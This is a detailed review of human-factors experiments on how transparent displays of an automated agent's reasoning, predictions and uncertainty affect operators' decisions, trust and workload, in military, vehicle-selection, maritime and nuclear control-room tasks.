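Other measures don't depend on people's own judgement. Eye trackers record where people look and for how long, and researchers often interpret longer fixations as a sign of harder mental work. But people may also look longer at a transparent display because it shows more that is worth reading. Two experiments in van de Merwe and colleagues' review measured fixations, and only one found that they grew longer with more transparency.

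Researchers can also give people a second task, such as spotting threats in a video, and see how much worse they do at it when the main display changes. If they do worse, the main task is probably using more of their mental capacity. This works only if people keep prioritizing the main task.

Many experiments report no significant change in workload. Transparency may add little workload, or the experiments may have had too few participants to detect an increase. The experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed had between 10 and 176 participants, and a null result from ten people is weak evidence that a transparent display adds no workload.

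### Measuring trust

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. Tatasciore and colleagues asked people to rate their agreement with six statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The average score was about 2.4 with the simpler display and 2.6 with the more transparent one.

The agent was right 75% of the time with both displays, and no point on a five-point scale corresponds to that level of reliability. The scores therefore show that people trusted the agent more, but not whether their trust better matched its reliability. To find that out from questionnaires, researchers would have to vary the agent's reliability and check whether trust rose and fell with it.

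Researchers can also measure what people do, but behaviour doesn't reflect trust alone. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, reliance also depends on how risky the decision is and how well the person could do the job by hand. An overloaded operator may accept a proposal she doubts because she has no time to work out a better one. The two measures capture different things, so a good experiment includes both.

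Researchers also use "reliance" in different ways. Chen and colleagues suggest using it for how much someone depends on the agent for information, and "compliance" for whether they follow its recommendations. An operator who consults only the agent but usually ignores its advice has high reliance and low compliance. Their matrix covers only compliance, so it counts a hit whether an operator checks a correct proposal against an intelligence report before accepting it or is complacent and accepts it unread. Researchers can distinguish these operators only when the agent is wrong or when they also record what people checked.

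### Separating the kind of information from the amount

Even with good measures, an experiment may not show which part of a display caused an effect. All 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed added information cumulatively. In an SAT-based experiment, for example, the first display might show Level 1, the second Levels 1 and 2, and the third all three levels.

Each step in this design gives the person a new kind of information and more information overall. If she does better with the last display, the predictions may have helped, perhaps only because she could check them against the reasoning, or the fuller screen may have made her look longer before deciding. If she does no better, the predictions may be useless, or the effort of reading everything may have cancelled out their benefit.

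Suppose, as an invented example, that people make 60% of decisions correctly with Level 1, 70% with Levels 1 and 2, and 80% with all three. Levels 2 and 3 each seem to add ten points. A fourth display showing only Levels 1 and 3 would test this. If people scored 80% with it, Level 2's reasoning would add nothing once they had Level 3's predictions. If they scored 60%, the predictions would help only alongside the reasoning. The first three displays can't distinguish these cases because their results are the same in both.

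The fourth display also makes it easier to separate the effect of the kind of information from the effect of its amount. If designers keep the reasoning and the predictions to about the same length, people who see Levels 1 and 2 have as much to read as people who see Levels 1 and 3, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the kind of information. Researchers could also test a display padded with irrelevant material as a control. If people accept more proposals with the padding than without it, having more on the screen is enough to make them more willing to agree.

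Some experiments separate the levels even less. Tatasciore and colleagues compared a display roughly equivalent to SAT Level 1 with one that also covered Levels 2 and 3. This comparison can show whether adding Levels 2 and 3 together helped, but not whether the reasoning or the predictions were responsible. That may be enough for someone choosing between those two displays. Van de Merwe and colleagues listed finding out which types of information are valuable as a priority for future research.

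## What did the Army's own experiments find?

The researchers who developed the SAT model tested it on three simulated systems: a planner for groups of unmanned vehicles, a supply robot that travels with soldiers on foot, and an adviser that suggests detours for a convoy. A more transparent display helped people judge the planner's proposals but had mixed effects on people who watched the robot. Giving a short reason for the convoy adviser's suggestions helped a great deal, but adding one more number to the reason undid most of the gain.

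### A planner that proposes missions

The planner belonged to IMPACT, a US Department of Defense project to build an agent that could manage several unmanned vehicles at once. The operator worked with "plays", templates for tasks such as scouting a route with a certain number of drones and ground vehicles, and the agent recommended one. For experiments with college students, the researchers simulated the agent so they could quickly change how much its display showed.

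In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) had an agent recommend two plans for each mission, a favourite and a backup. Every participant used three displays. One showed the basic plan (SAT Level 1), a second added the agent's reasoning (Level 2), and a third also added its predictions and their uncertainty (Level 3). Participants completed eight missions with each display, and in three of them the agent was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

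Mistakes of this kind are a good test of a transparent display. To find one, the operator has to notice that the agent left something out, which is easier if the display lists what the agent took into account. Checking the agent's calculations won't reveal the omission, because the calculations may be correct.

People made better decisions with each addition to the display. They also trusted the agent more and found it easier to use. Their response times did not rise, and neither did their workload, in either ratings or objective measures. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, a 2018 review of all three programmes by Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, adds that trust was best calibrated with the fullest display.

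The review doesn't give the acceptance and rejection rates, so it is hard to tell how often people accepted wrong plans. Always accepting the agent's top recommendation would have been right in five of eight missions, so the baseline for any score is 62.5%. Each person saw only three wrong recommendations per display, so the result depends on averaging across many people.

Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with three displays. The first showed the plan and the reasoning, the second added predictions, and the third also added uncertainty information (U). According to Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, people again did best with the fullest display, and their workload again did not rise. But this time they took significantly longer to respond when the display showed more.

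The reviewers suggest that people spent the extra time reading. The layout may explain why this happened only in the second study. Mercado and colleagues conveyed much of the information through a pie chart and the appearance of the vehicles on the map, whereas Stowers and colleagues put most of it in a separate area below the map, as text and sliding bars. If that is right, how long people take depends partly on how a display presents information, not only on how much it presents. Taking longer is fine if people use the time to check the plan, although it could matter a lot to an operator with seconds to decide.

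The two studies agree less closely on trust. In the original experiment, transparency raised people's trust in the agent's ability to suggest and make decisions. In the follow-up, it raised their trust in the agent's ability to analyse information. These are different parts of a trust questionnaire, so the follow-up is weaker confirmation than if trust had risen in the same part both times.

### A robot that people only watched

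The Autonomous Squad Member is a simulated supply robot that travels to a meeting point on its own. It weighs competing aims, such as finishing the mission and saving resources for later, then chooses an action, such as moving forward, going around an obstacle or taking cover. The experiments used monitoring tasks, so people did not approve or reject its choices.

Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, divided 45 college students into three groups, all of which watched an icon of the robot move along a set path on a map. One group saw only the robot's current status, another also saw the regions that would help or hinder it, and the third saw all of this plus the robot's projected status and uncertainty. The researchers expected each addition to improve the students' answers to questions about what the robot was doing.

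Boyce and colleagues found no significant differences in the answers or in workload. On one of three trust questionnaires, the group that saw the helpful and hazardous regions trusted the robot more after the experiment than before it, but no other group did, including the one with the fullest display. They nevertheless concluded that their work demonstrated the potential of transparency displays to improve soldiers' trust and situation awareness. The awareness results do not support that conclusion, and none of the participants took part as soldiers. But the groups averaged 15 people, so the experiment is not strong evidence that transparency fails either.

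Selkowitz and colleagues (2017) found more. They replaced the map regions with a small panel of icons readable at a glance. Every participant used all four versions of the display, in varying order, which makes the design more sensitive because each person's results are compared with their own. Participants watched for threats in a virtual environment while keeping track of the robot.

The basic display showed the robot's goal, location and resources, and what it had perceived of its surroundings and the squad. The next version added the main reason for its current action, such as saving time. A third added its predictions, such as its travel time and resource use. The last added auras around the icons to show the robot's uncertainty about them.

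Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues report that people understood the robot's reasoning better when they saw its predictions than when they saw only its state and motive. They were also better at predicting its next state with the display that showed predictions than with either simpler one. How well people perceived the basic facts did not differ between displays. The gains were modest, since the choice of display accounted for about 6% of the variation in comprehension scores.

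People could read the robot's forecast off the screen, so their better predictions are less interesting than their better comprehension. Comprehension improved when the researchers added predictions to the display, even though the information about the robot's reasoning stayed the same. Perhaps it is easier to see why a robot is hurrying when the screen also shows its predicted arrival time. Trust was also highest with the display that showed predictions.

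Adding information about uncertainty did not further improve awareness, and trust fell slightly but not significantly. With the planner, people had done best when they could see the agent's uncertainty. Both findings could be right because the tasks differed. Someone deciding whether to accept a plan can use that information to reject a shaky one, but someone who only has to answer questions about a robot has no use for it. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues also thought that the robot task did not call for that level of detail. The experiment therefore doesn't show that supervisors in general can do without knowing how unsure an agent is.

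### When the robot made mistakes

The last Squad Member study, led by Julia Wright, tested how the robot's mistakes affected people's trust. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory's announcement of the results, *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), noted that most earlier research had used agents that never made mistakes.

Participants watched simulated teams of soldiers and a robot cross a training course. The soldiers always responded correctly to what they met, but the robot sometimes misunderstood the situation and did the wrong thing. The robot always showed its actions, the reasons for them and the expected outcomes. In some trials it also showed the underlying logic of its decisions. The experiment did not include a robot that explained nothing.

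People's opinions of the robot depended mainly on whether they had seen it make a mistake. People who had seen one trusted the robot less and rated it as less reliable, likeable, intelligent and safe. Their ratings recovered slowly if the robot made no more mistakes, but these people stayed less confident in their own judgement of its reliability than people who had never seen an error. Showing more of the robot's logic raised trust only when the robot was collecting or filtering information.

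The headline, that reliability may matter more than reasoning, doesn't necessarily mean that the display failed. Trust should follow reliability, so a slow recovery in trust may be a sign of good calibration. Suppose one person has seen a robot handle ten events with one mistake, and another has seen ten without a mistake. After ten more events without a mistake, the robot's success rate has risen from 90% to 95% for the first person, but it is still 100% for the second. On that evidence alone, the first person should still trust the robot less. To tell whether people had marked the robot down too far, a reader would need to compare their ratings with its actual error rate, but the announcement gives neither that rate nor the number of participants.

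### A convoy adviser that gave its reasons

RoboLeader is a simulated agent that works between a human supervisor and a team of robots. In earlier experiments it reduced people's workload and improved their performance, but people followed it too readily when it had a lot of autonomy. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments on whether people would follow RoboLeader less blindly if it explained its reasoning. Each had 60 participants, whose average age was about 21. The same experiments form the core of Wright's 2016 doctoral dissertation, *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*.

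Each participant supervised a convoy of her own vehicle, a drone and an unmanned ground vehicle as it drove through a simulated town. Icons on a map marked possible hazards on the planned route, such as a bomb or dense fog. A commander then sent messages confirming the hazard or saying that the route was safe. As the convoy approached the area, RoboLeader suggested a detour, and the participant either accepted it or kept to the original route.

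RoboLeader made six suggestions in each mission, and four of them were right. Over three missions of about half an hour each, every participant judged 12 right suggestions and 6 wrong ones. Participants also watched camera feeds for hostile people, answered questions about the situation and ignored messages meant for other units. A message arrived about every 30 seconds. The simulation paused while participants decided about a detour, but not during their other tasks.

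The researchers gave each of three versions of RoboLeader's message to 20 people. One version only notified them of a recommended route change. Another gave the reason, for example a possible improvised explosive device. The third gave the reason and the age of the report behind it, for example one hour. In the first experiment, the map showed trouble only on the original route, and participants knew nothing specific about the detour.

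People who got only the notice accepted an average of 3.25 of the six wrong suggestions. People who also got the reason accepted about 1.1. If the reason had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance only about once in a thousand experiments. People who got both the reason and the age of the report accepted 2.65, significantly more than those who got the reason without the age and not far below those who got only the notice. All three groups rejected only about one of the 12 right suggestions, so the reason had not made people suspicious of every suggestion.

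The improvement in total score was smaller because most of RoboLeader's suggestions were right, and someone who accepted all of them would have made 12 correct decisions out of 18. People averaged 14.1 with the notice, 15.7 with the reason, and 14.7 with the reason and the age.

### Why the reason helped

The reason RoboLeader gave added no new information. Wright and colleagues point out that everyone already had all the information needed to route the convoy correctly without RoboLeader. The bomb icon was on the map, and the commander's message was in another window.

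The reason probably helped because it showed people what to check. If RoboLeader recommends a detour because of a possible bomb, and the commander has just reported that there is no bomb, the operator can reject the recommendation. If RoboLeader only announces a detour, she first has to work out which threat prompted it while also watching the cameras. Wright and colleagues describe the benefit slightly differently, as greater confidence in overriding a mistaken suggestion. Both explanations fit the finding that the reason did not raise workload or slow people down.

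The group that was given RoboLeader's reason made the best decisions but gave the agent the lowest usability ratings. It also trusted the agent significantly less than the group that was told both the reason and the age of the report, although the agent was equally reliable for everyone. With the planner, by contrast, both trust and decisions improved as the display became more transparent. A designer who relied on questionnaires would have picked a version of RoboLeader that led to worse decisions.

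The experiment scored operators as wrong when they accepted an unnecessary detour, but the researchers had told everyone that the proposed detour was at least as safe as the original route. Some of the acceptances that Wright and colleagues counted as complacent may therefore have come from people who reasonably saw no harm in the detour. This weakens the claim that the notice-only group, which received no reasons, was complacent, but not the finding that giving reasons changed what operators did.

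### Why the age of the report undid the gain

The researchers told participants that the extra number was the time since RoboLeader received the information, but not how to use it, which isn't obvious. A four-hour-old report of a bomb could mean that someone has probably dealt with the bomb by now, or that the bomb is still there after four hours.

Wright and colleagues think this ambiguity led people to defer to the agent. An operator who can't tell whether a fact counts for or against a recommendation may assume the agent has already taken it into account. The number could also have made the message look more thorough, although the experiment didn't test that.

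The paper also presents the result as a warning about giving people too much information. That is harder to accept, because the addition was a single number in a message of about ten words. Too much information should have made people feel more pressed, but those who saw the age reported less time pressure than those who saw only the reason (about 46 against 62 on a 100-point scale) and less frustration (34 against 49).

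The experiment can't show whether the problem was the amount of information or its ambiguity, because the only condition with more information was also the only one with ambiguous information. Another group could have seen the same number after learning a simple rule, such as that reports more than three hours old are unreliable. If that group had done at least as well as the people who saw only the reason, the result would suggest explaining each item rather than showing fewer. Without that test, the experiment doesn't establish that transparency does harm beyond some level.

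### What changed when the map showed both routes

In the second experiment, with 60 new participants, the map also showed possible threats on the detour, so RoboLeader gave fuller reasons. It listed every threat and the weight it gave each, such as high for a bomb, medium for a sniper and low for fog. The version that included ages gave one for each threat.

The table shows the average results of both experiments. The last column estimates d′, a measure of how well people told right suggestions from wrong ones. It is only a rough guide because it is calculated from group averages.

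| Trouble shown on | RoboLeader's message | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | Correct decisions (of 18) | Rough d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original route | Notice only | 3.3 | 0.9 | 14.1 | 1.4 |
| Original route | Reason | 1.1 | 1.1 | 15.7 | 2.2 |
| Original route | Reason and age | 2.7 | 0.8 | 14.7 | 1.7 |
| Both routes | Notice only | 1.0 | 3.8 | 13.2 | 1.5 |
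| Both routes | Reason | 0.9 | 3.8 | 13.3 | 1.5 |
| Both routes | Reason and age | 1.5 | 3.1 | 13.4 | 1.3 |

Some rows don't add up exactly to 18 because the published averages are slightly inconsistent. A later chapter of the same report gives slightly different figures for the first experiment, which would narrow the gap between "reason" and "reason and age" but not change the order.

When the map showed both routes, people accepted few wrong suggestions even if RoboLeader gave no reason. Adding the reason made no significant difference, and neither did adding the age of the information. Wright and colleagues take the low number of wrong acceptances as strong evidence that knowing more about the surroundings can reduce complacency, even without an explanation from the agent.

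But the other columns show that people with the fuller map also rejected three or four of the 12 right suggestions, compared with about one in the first experiment. For those who got only a notice, d′ hardly changed between the experiments, which suggests that the fuller map made them more inclined to reject suggestions but not noticeably better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Wright's dissertation also reports that people with more information about their surroundings rejected more of the agent's recommendations, however much of its reasoning they could see.

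Accuracy fell most among people who were given the reason. They made 15.7 correct decisions with the simpler map and 13.3 with the fuller one, despite taking about five seconds longer over each decision. With the simpler map, they had to check one claim against one message, but with the fuller one they had to compare several threats on two routes and judge whether RoboLeader had weighted them sensibly. A list of weights shows how the agent reached its answer, but it doesn't establish whether a sniper on one road is worse than a bomb on the other.

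This explanation is tentative, because the second experiment changed both the map and the explanations. It also relies on comparing groups from separate experiments, to which the researchers did not randomly assign people. Still, the results make it unlikely that stating a reason always helps. It helped when operators lacked a good view of the situation and the reason gave them something easy to verify.

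### Complacency or overload?

People can accept bad advice because they aren't checking it, or because they are trying to check it and can't keep up. Complacent operators need something to draw them back into the task, while overloaded operators need less to do. Wright and colleagues used eye tracking, decision times and personality tests to distinguish complacency from overload.

The eye tracker recorded the number and length of people's fixations and the size of their pupils, which tend to widen with mental effort. Long fixations are ambiguous, because vigilance studies have linked them to daydreaming as well as to hard thinking.

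In the first experiment, the researchers had complete eye data for only 36 of the 60 people and found no significant differences. In the second, with data from 52 people, pupils were wider on average in those who got only the notice (3.77 mm) than in those who got reasons (about 3.45 mm). Reasons may have made the work easier, but the overall effect of the three messages on pupil size was not significant. The fixation measures did not differ.

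The evidence from the first experiment points towards complacency, and none of these results show that the age of the report overloaded people. People who saw the age felt less pressed and correctly answered more questions about objects and people around the convoy than those who saw only the reason. Wright and colleagues suspect that those who saw the age neglected other duties, in particular by leaving the choice of route to RoboLeader.

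Overload is more plausible in the second experiment, where the messages were much longer. In that experiment, people who saw the ages spotted about 40 targets on the cameras and those who saw only the reasons spotted about 48, although the difference was just short of the usual threshold for significance. People with smaller working memories also accepted more wrong suggestions, but this was true across all three groups, and the people who saw the ages did not report a higher workload than the others. The evidence is too mixed to tell whether overload was the cause.

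Decision times did not help much either, because the researchers interpreted them in such different ways that the times could be made to fit almost any result. They expected hasty decisions to be a sign of complacency. In the first experiment, however, the people who got the reason were quickest when they accepted a wrong suggestion, yet they made the fewest such mistakes. In the second, people who got the reason took longer over wrong acceptances than over correct rejections, which the researchers attributed to errors of judgement. Where the two times were similar, they saw possible complacency.

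The eye-tracking data would have been more useful if it had been analyzed for where people looked just before each decision. A complacent operator would not look at the commander's messages, while an overloaded operator would look at them and still get the answer wrong. Wright and colleagues instead averaged the data over whole missions, which include long stretches of watching the cameras, so the averages obscure the moments that could have distinguished the two explanations.

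The personality results need similar caution. Before the second experiment, participants filled in a questionnaire that uses people's attitudes to automation to score their potential for complacency. Low scorers rejected more wrong suggestions than high scorers, but only when RoboLeader gave reasons. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues concluded that giving reasons hurt complacency-prone people more than it helped anyone, and suggested that agents might adapt their explanations to the person.

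The statistics don't support going that far. The test found no significant difference in how the reasons affected high and low scorers. By chance, the group that got the reason also had 15 high scorers and only five low scorers, so the comparison there depends heavily on five people. In the first experiment, questionnaire scores did not predict any of the results. Anyone who wants to build a personalised display on this evidence should replicate the finding first.

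### What the three programmes share

All the agents were simulated, and the researchers decided in advance when each agent would be wrong. The planner failed in 37.5% of missions and a third of RoboLeader's suggestions were wrong, so people were regularly reminded that the agent could make mistakes. It isn't clear whether a short reason would still prompt an operator to check an agent that is wrong only once a month.

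Most participants were university students with no stake in the outcome. RoboLeader's participants had about an hour and a half of training and had to pass a test before they started, which is more preparation than many experiments provide but far less than a career of running convoys. Monitoring was also dull. Boyce and colleagues watched their participants through a camera in case anyone nodded off, and five people fell asleep during the two RoboLeader experiments. The RoboLeader researchers dropped those five from the analysis, which is normal practice but removes the people who would make the worst supervisors.

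The explanations were short and written in advance. RoboLeader's basic reason was a single phrase, and the robot's was an icon. Because the researchers controlled both the advice and the explanation, participants never saw a reason that misdescribed how the agent had reached its decision. The experiments tested only how people use accurate explanations that take a few seconds to read.

Jessie Chen, the lead author of the SAT model, worked on all three programmes, and several of her colleagues worked on more than one.

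## Do the benefits hold in other laboratories, and what do they cost?

Researchers outside the US Army have mostly confirmed that people judge an agent's proposals better when its display is more transparent. People improve mainly by accepting more of the agent's good advice, and they seldom get better at rejecting its bad advice. In nuclear control rooms, transparent displays helped operators who worked with automated components, but not operators who watched an agent run the whole plant.

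### The studies up to 2021

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched three databases for experiments on transparency in safety-critical work and narrowed 1,714 articles to 17. At least five of the 17 used the mission planner or the squad robot, so the set is not fully independent of the Army's results. The reviewers grouped the articles by what the participants had to do.

| Task | Studies | Situation awareness | Workload | Performance |
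|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging an agent's proposals | 6 | Measured once, with conflicting results | No change | More accurate in three studies, unchanged in one |
| Supervising an agent and taking over when needed | 5 | Better or unchanged | Usually lower, higher in one study | Usually better, but not with the plant-wide nuclear agent |
| Only watching an agent | 6 | Better in one study, otherwise unchanged | Mixed | Hardly measured |

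The gains were clearest in tasks where people accept or reject an agent's proposals. In three studies, people who saw more of the agent's workings accepted more correct proposals and rejected more incorrect ones, and no study of these tasks found that workload rose. Response times fell in two studies, rose in one and stayed the same in another.

In one of the proposal studies, airline pilots chose alternative landing sites with the help of an automated flight planner, and they checked its plans less when its display was more transparent. They may have needed fewer checks because they could see the planner's reasons, but they may also have become complacent, and the number of checks is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

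Two of the supervision studies involved several drones of different kinds. The display either drew each drone's past, current and planned path or showed messages from the drone about what it could do by itself and what it needed from the operator, such as control of its altitude and speed. Operators' situation awareness improved and their workload fell. These messages cover the division of labour, which Lyons included in his account of transparency but the original SAT model left out.

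By contrast, Guznov, Lyons and colleagues (2020) found that more detailed messages from a robot raised people's ratings of their workload without improving their awareness or performance. The basic messages covered what the robot saw and what it was doing, such as turning left because of an obstacle on the right. The detailed ones added that it was turning to avoid a collision. People could have guessed that, so the longer messages gave them more to read but no new information.

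Van de Merwe and colleagues could not calculate an average effect, because several of the studies reported few or no statistics. Sargent, Walters and Wickens calculated one in a 2023 meta-analysis. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) summarises their findings as a large benefit to accuracy, a medium benefit to speed, better situation awareness and more dependence on the automation.

Part of the gain in accuracy may come from people relying on the agent more. If the agent is better at the job than they are, following it raises their accuracy even when their understanding doesn't improve.

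The reviewers found no study in which transparency made decisions less accurate. But Tatasciore and colleagues cite an unmanned-vehicle experiment by Bhaskara and others in which it did. People agreed with the agent more, rejected fewer of its wrong proposals, and became worse at telling right proposals from wrong ones.

### Choosing a vehicle with an imperfect adviser

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have since run a series of experiments using the same proposal task, designed in consultation with Australian defence scientists. The participant chooses one of two unmanned vehicles for a mission. She compares how soon each would arrive, how easily others could discover it and how much fuel it would use, giving each criterion the weight shown on the screen. A map marks conditions such as storms that change these figures. A decision aid called the Recommender proposes one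 vehicle as Plan A and offers the other as Plan B.

The fullest display adds a bar chart for each criterion. Symbols above the bars show which conditions the Recommender has included and how much it has added or subtracted for each. If the Recommender leaves out a storm, the storm's symbol is missing from the chart. If it miscalculates the storm's effect, the number on the chart differs from the number on the map. Someone who compares the chart with the map can therefore find every mistake.

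In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues used this task to test whether transparency matters more when an agent is less reliable. They divided 193 students and local residents into four groups, each of which completed 120 missions. The Recommender was reliable in 65% of missions for two groups and in 90% for the other two. At each level of reliability, one group saw the fullest display, while the other saw the Recommender's final scores but not how it had calculated them.

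People with the fullest display took 13.5 seconds on average to reach a correct decision, compared with 18.0 seconds for the others. They also rated their workload slightly lower (53 out of 100, compared with 58) and had a higher hit rate (94%, compared with 88%). People with the plainer display had fewer hits when the Recommender was less reliable, but the Recommender's reliability hardly affected the hit rate with the fullest display.

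Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency protects against disuse, in which people reject good advice because the agent has often been wrong before. Their way of counting hits makes this less certain. A decision counted as a hit only if the participant also judged correctly whether the Recommender's information was accurate. Someone who accepted a right plan but missed a harmless error in the calculation would lose the hit, even though they had not rejected good advice. An unreliable Recommender also gives people more errors to overlook.

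The fullest display showed the evidence for every mistake the Recommender made, but there is no sign that it helped people catch wrong plans. When the Recommender was 90% reliable, people rejected 65% of its wrong plans with the fullest display and 67% with the plainer one. These rates are imprecise because the Recommender gave inaccurate information in only 12 of the 120 missions, so each participant saw at most 12 wrong plans.

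Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people with a reliable Recommender stopped examining the charts closely. The researchers did not record where people looked, so some people may instead have examined the charts and misunderstood them.

### Telling people when the agent is unsure

One way to counter inattention is to tell people when to pay attention. Tatasciore and colleagues tried this in the 2024 experiment on the same task in which transparency raised both d′ and the tendency to agree. For about half of the 131 participants, the Recommender labelled each proposal "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". Proposals labelled "highly confident" were right 90% of the time and those labelled "somewhat confident" 60% of the time, and the researchers told participants this.

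Adding the labels had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload, trust or usability. On average, people made about 85 correct decisions per 100 missions with the labels and 84 without them. But people did respond to the labels, rejecting 74% of the wrong plans with the less confident label and only 64% of those with the more confident one. They also accepted fewer of the right plans when the label was less confident, 87% compared with 91%. Their ability to tell right plans from wrong ones (d′) was about the same for both labels, so the difference was in how readily they agreed with a plan.

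The label could not have helped much by itself. In every 100 missions, 50 proposals carried the less confident label, and 30 of those were right, so rejecting them all would have meant losing 30 good plans to avoid 20 bad ones. The label could help only by prompting people to check the charts more carefully, and the fullest display did not make them any better at using the label.

This result seems to conflict with the planner experiments, where people did best when they could see uncertainty information (U), but the two displays conveyed different things. The planner's display concerned uncertainty in particular inputs, such as how fog might affect a vehicle's speed, so an operator could tell which figure to question. The Recommender's label, such as "somewhat confident", expressed confidence in the whole proposal and didn't show which part was in doubt.

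The same experiment allows a rough comparison with people working alone. Participants chose the right vehicle about 83% of the time in 20 practice missions without the Recommender. Based on the published hit and rejection rates, they were also right about 83% of the time with the Recommender and the simplest display, and about 87% with the fullest display. The simplest display therefore made people faster but no more accurate than they had been alone, and transparency raised accuracy by about four percentage points. Some of that gain may be due to experience, because the practice missions came first.

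### Letting people choose how much to see

People might study a chart more carefully if they ask for it. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), participants worked with a Recommender that was right 80% of the time. The researchers fixed the display in some missions and let participants choose between the simplest and fullest displays in others.

In the first of two experiments, 73 students chose the fullest display in 39% of missions. They chose it more often for missions they had rated as difficult, but not for missions in which a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. Twelve never chose it. In the second experiment, 88 students chose it in 43% of missions and 21 never chose it, even though it appeared at once and took up little extra space.

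People were no more accurate when they chose than when the display was fixed. In the first experiment, they also rated their workload higher when they had to choose, but the second experiment, which measured workload after every mission, did not confirm this. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a study by Vered and colleagues (2020) in which people asked for extra information in 68% of trials. These people decided faster than those who had to step through all of the information, and about as accurately. Providing information on request may therefore save time without improving accuracy.

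Among the fixed displays, the fullest did not raise d′ in the first experiment. In the second, it had no advantage over the simplest among people who used it in their first 50 missions, but it had a clear advantage in both d′ and speed among people who used it in their last 50. People may need practice before they can use a complex display. If so, an experiment that gives each participant a few minutes with a display, or a workplace trial that lasts one afternoon, will understate its value.

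Because these results were weaker than their earlier ones, Tatasciore and colleagues pooled all six of their experiments that compared the simplest and fullest displays. On average, the fullest display raised the hit rate and d′, sped up correct decisions, lowered workload and increased trust. People did not reject wrong plans more often with it, and they were more inclined to agree with the agent. The pooled estimate is better evidence than any single experiment, particularly because it includes the weaker results, but all six experiments come from one research group and use one task.

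### Finding a hostile ship

In the vehicle task, all the evidence is on the screen at once, but someone watching radar, a patient or a spreading fire has to build up a judgement as evidence arrives. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, tested transparency in a task of the second kind.

The analysis covered 126 of the people recruited online. Each participant steered a ship among six others, one of which was hostile. The hostile ship either hunted the participant's ship by closing in on it or shadowed it by copying its moves. All the ships sometimes moved at random, so a single move was weak evidence of hostility. From the sixth move, an aid highlighted the ship that its algorithm ranked as the most likely threat. Half the participants also saw a sentence giving the reason, namely the number of recent moves in which that ship had hunted or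 shadowed them.

People identified the hostile ship and its behaviour correctly in about half the trials without the aid and in 75% with it. The aid was right 87% of the time, so they would have done better by always following it. The sentence made no significant difference to accuracy or to the number of moves people made before deciding. When the aid was wrong, people followed it in 74% of cases with the sentence and 68% without, a difference that was also not significant. But those who saw the sentence trusted the aid more, rating it 5.5 out of 7 compared with 5.0.

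People apparently read the sentence, since they paused for 2.3 seconds when it first appeared, compared with 1.7 seconds on the move before. Patton and colleagues offer two explanations for why it did not help. Tracking six ships may have left people with no capacity to use it, or they may not have needed it, because they could recognise a ship's behaviour once the aid had drawn their attention to that ship. When they picked the right ship, they also named the right behaviour 93% of the time.

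The content of the sentence may also have mattered, because it gave the evidence against the highlighted ship but no comparable figure for the other five. A score of 9 moves out of 15 is strong evidence if the next ship has 4, but almost none if it has 8. To notice that the aid had picked the wrong ship, participants still had to keep that comparison in their heads.

### Nuclear control rooms

The studies with the most qualified participants took place in simulated nuclear control rooms. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed operators.

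Two of them concerned automation that controlled individual components of the plant. In the transparent version, the plant displays showed next to each component what the automation was doing. There were also separate displays for inspecting controllers and programs, and messages about the automation's activities. Operators who had this information responded faster to faults, noticed more departures from normal conditions, completed more of their goals and found the work less complex.

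In one of these two experiments, operators were told what equipment had failed but not why, and their ratings of their own awareness did not change. In the other, some messages also gave the cause, and the ratings rose. This fits the SAT view that reasons are useful in addition to a report of the current state, but the evidence is limited because it relies on self-ratings.

In the remaining experiment, an agent carried out a cold start-up of the whole plant. Operators monitored the agent and stepped in when something interrupted it. Without transparency, they had to work out what the agent was doing from the plant's readings. The transparent version added two displays showing the current step in the sequence, any alerts, and the agent's upcoming and past actions.

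The extra displays did not improve awareness, workload or the achievement of goals. Operators who had them noticed fewer departures from normal conditions and checked system information less often. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that designers should be cautious about extending the transparency principle from components to agents.

Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators may have struggled to watch the plant and the agent at the same time, and that the new displays drew their attention away from the plant. If so, the harm came from where the information appeared. In the component experiments, much of the information was on displays the operators were already watching, whereas the agent's displays were separate. The experiments therefore differ in layout as well as in the kind of automation. Researchers could separate the two effects by repeating the start-up with the agent's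 current step and next action shown on the plant displays.

Until someone does that, the result is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that agents are a special case. It still matters more than a single experiment normally would, because the start-up is the closest of these tasks to supervising a system that carries out a long job by itself.

Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) add in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a report for the US Department of Energy, that plant owners and regulators also need to understand such a system, because after a failure they must be able to trace what the automation did. A complete history suits an investigator with weeks to read it, but showing it on an extra screen may distract the operator.

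### Does transparency really add no workload?

Only two of the 17 studies in the 2022 review found that transparency increased workload. They were the study by Guznov and colleagues and the squad-robot experiment in which people's fixations grew longer. The table shows people's own ratings next to what they did, for studies that recorded one or both.

| Study | What the fuller version added | Self-rated workload | Time taken or other behaviour |
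|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues, planner | Reasons, predictions and uncertainty, largely as graphics | No change | No change in response time |
| Stowers and colleagues, planner | Predictions and uncertainty, mostly as text and sliding bars | No change | Slower responses |
| Guznov and colleagues, robot | The purpose of each manoeuvre, as text | Higher | No change in performance |
| Gegoff and colleagues, vehicles | The calculation behind each score, as charts | 58 to 53 out of 100 | 18.0 to 13.5 seconds |
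| Tatasciore and colleagues, vehicles (2024) | Scores and the calculation behind them, as charts | 4.5 to 4.2 out of 10 | 11.7 to 10.7 seconds |
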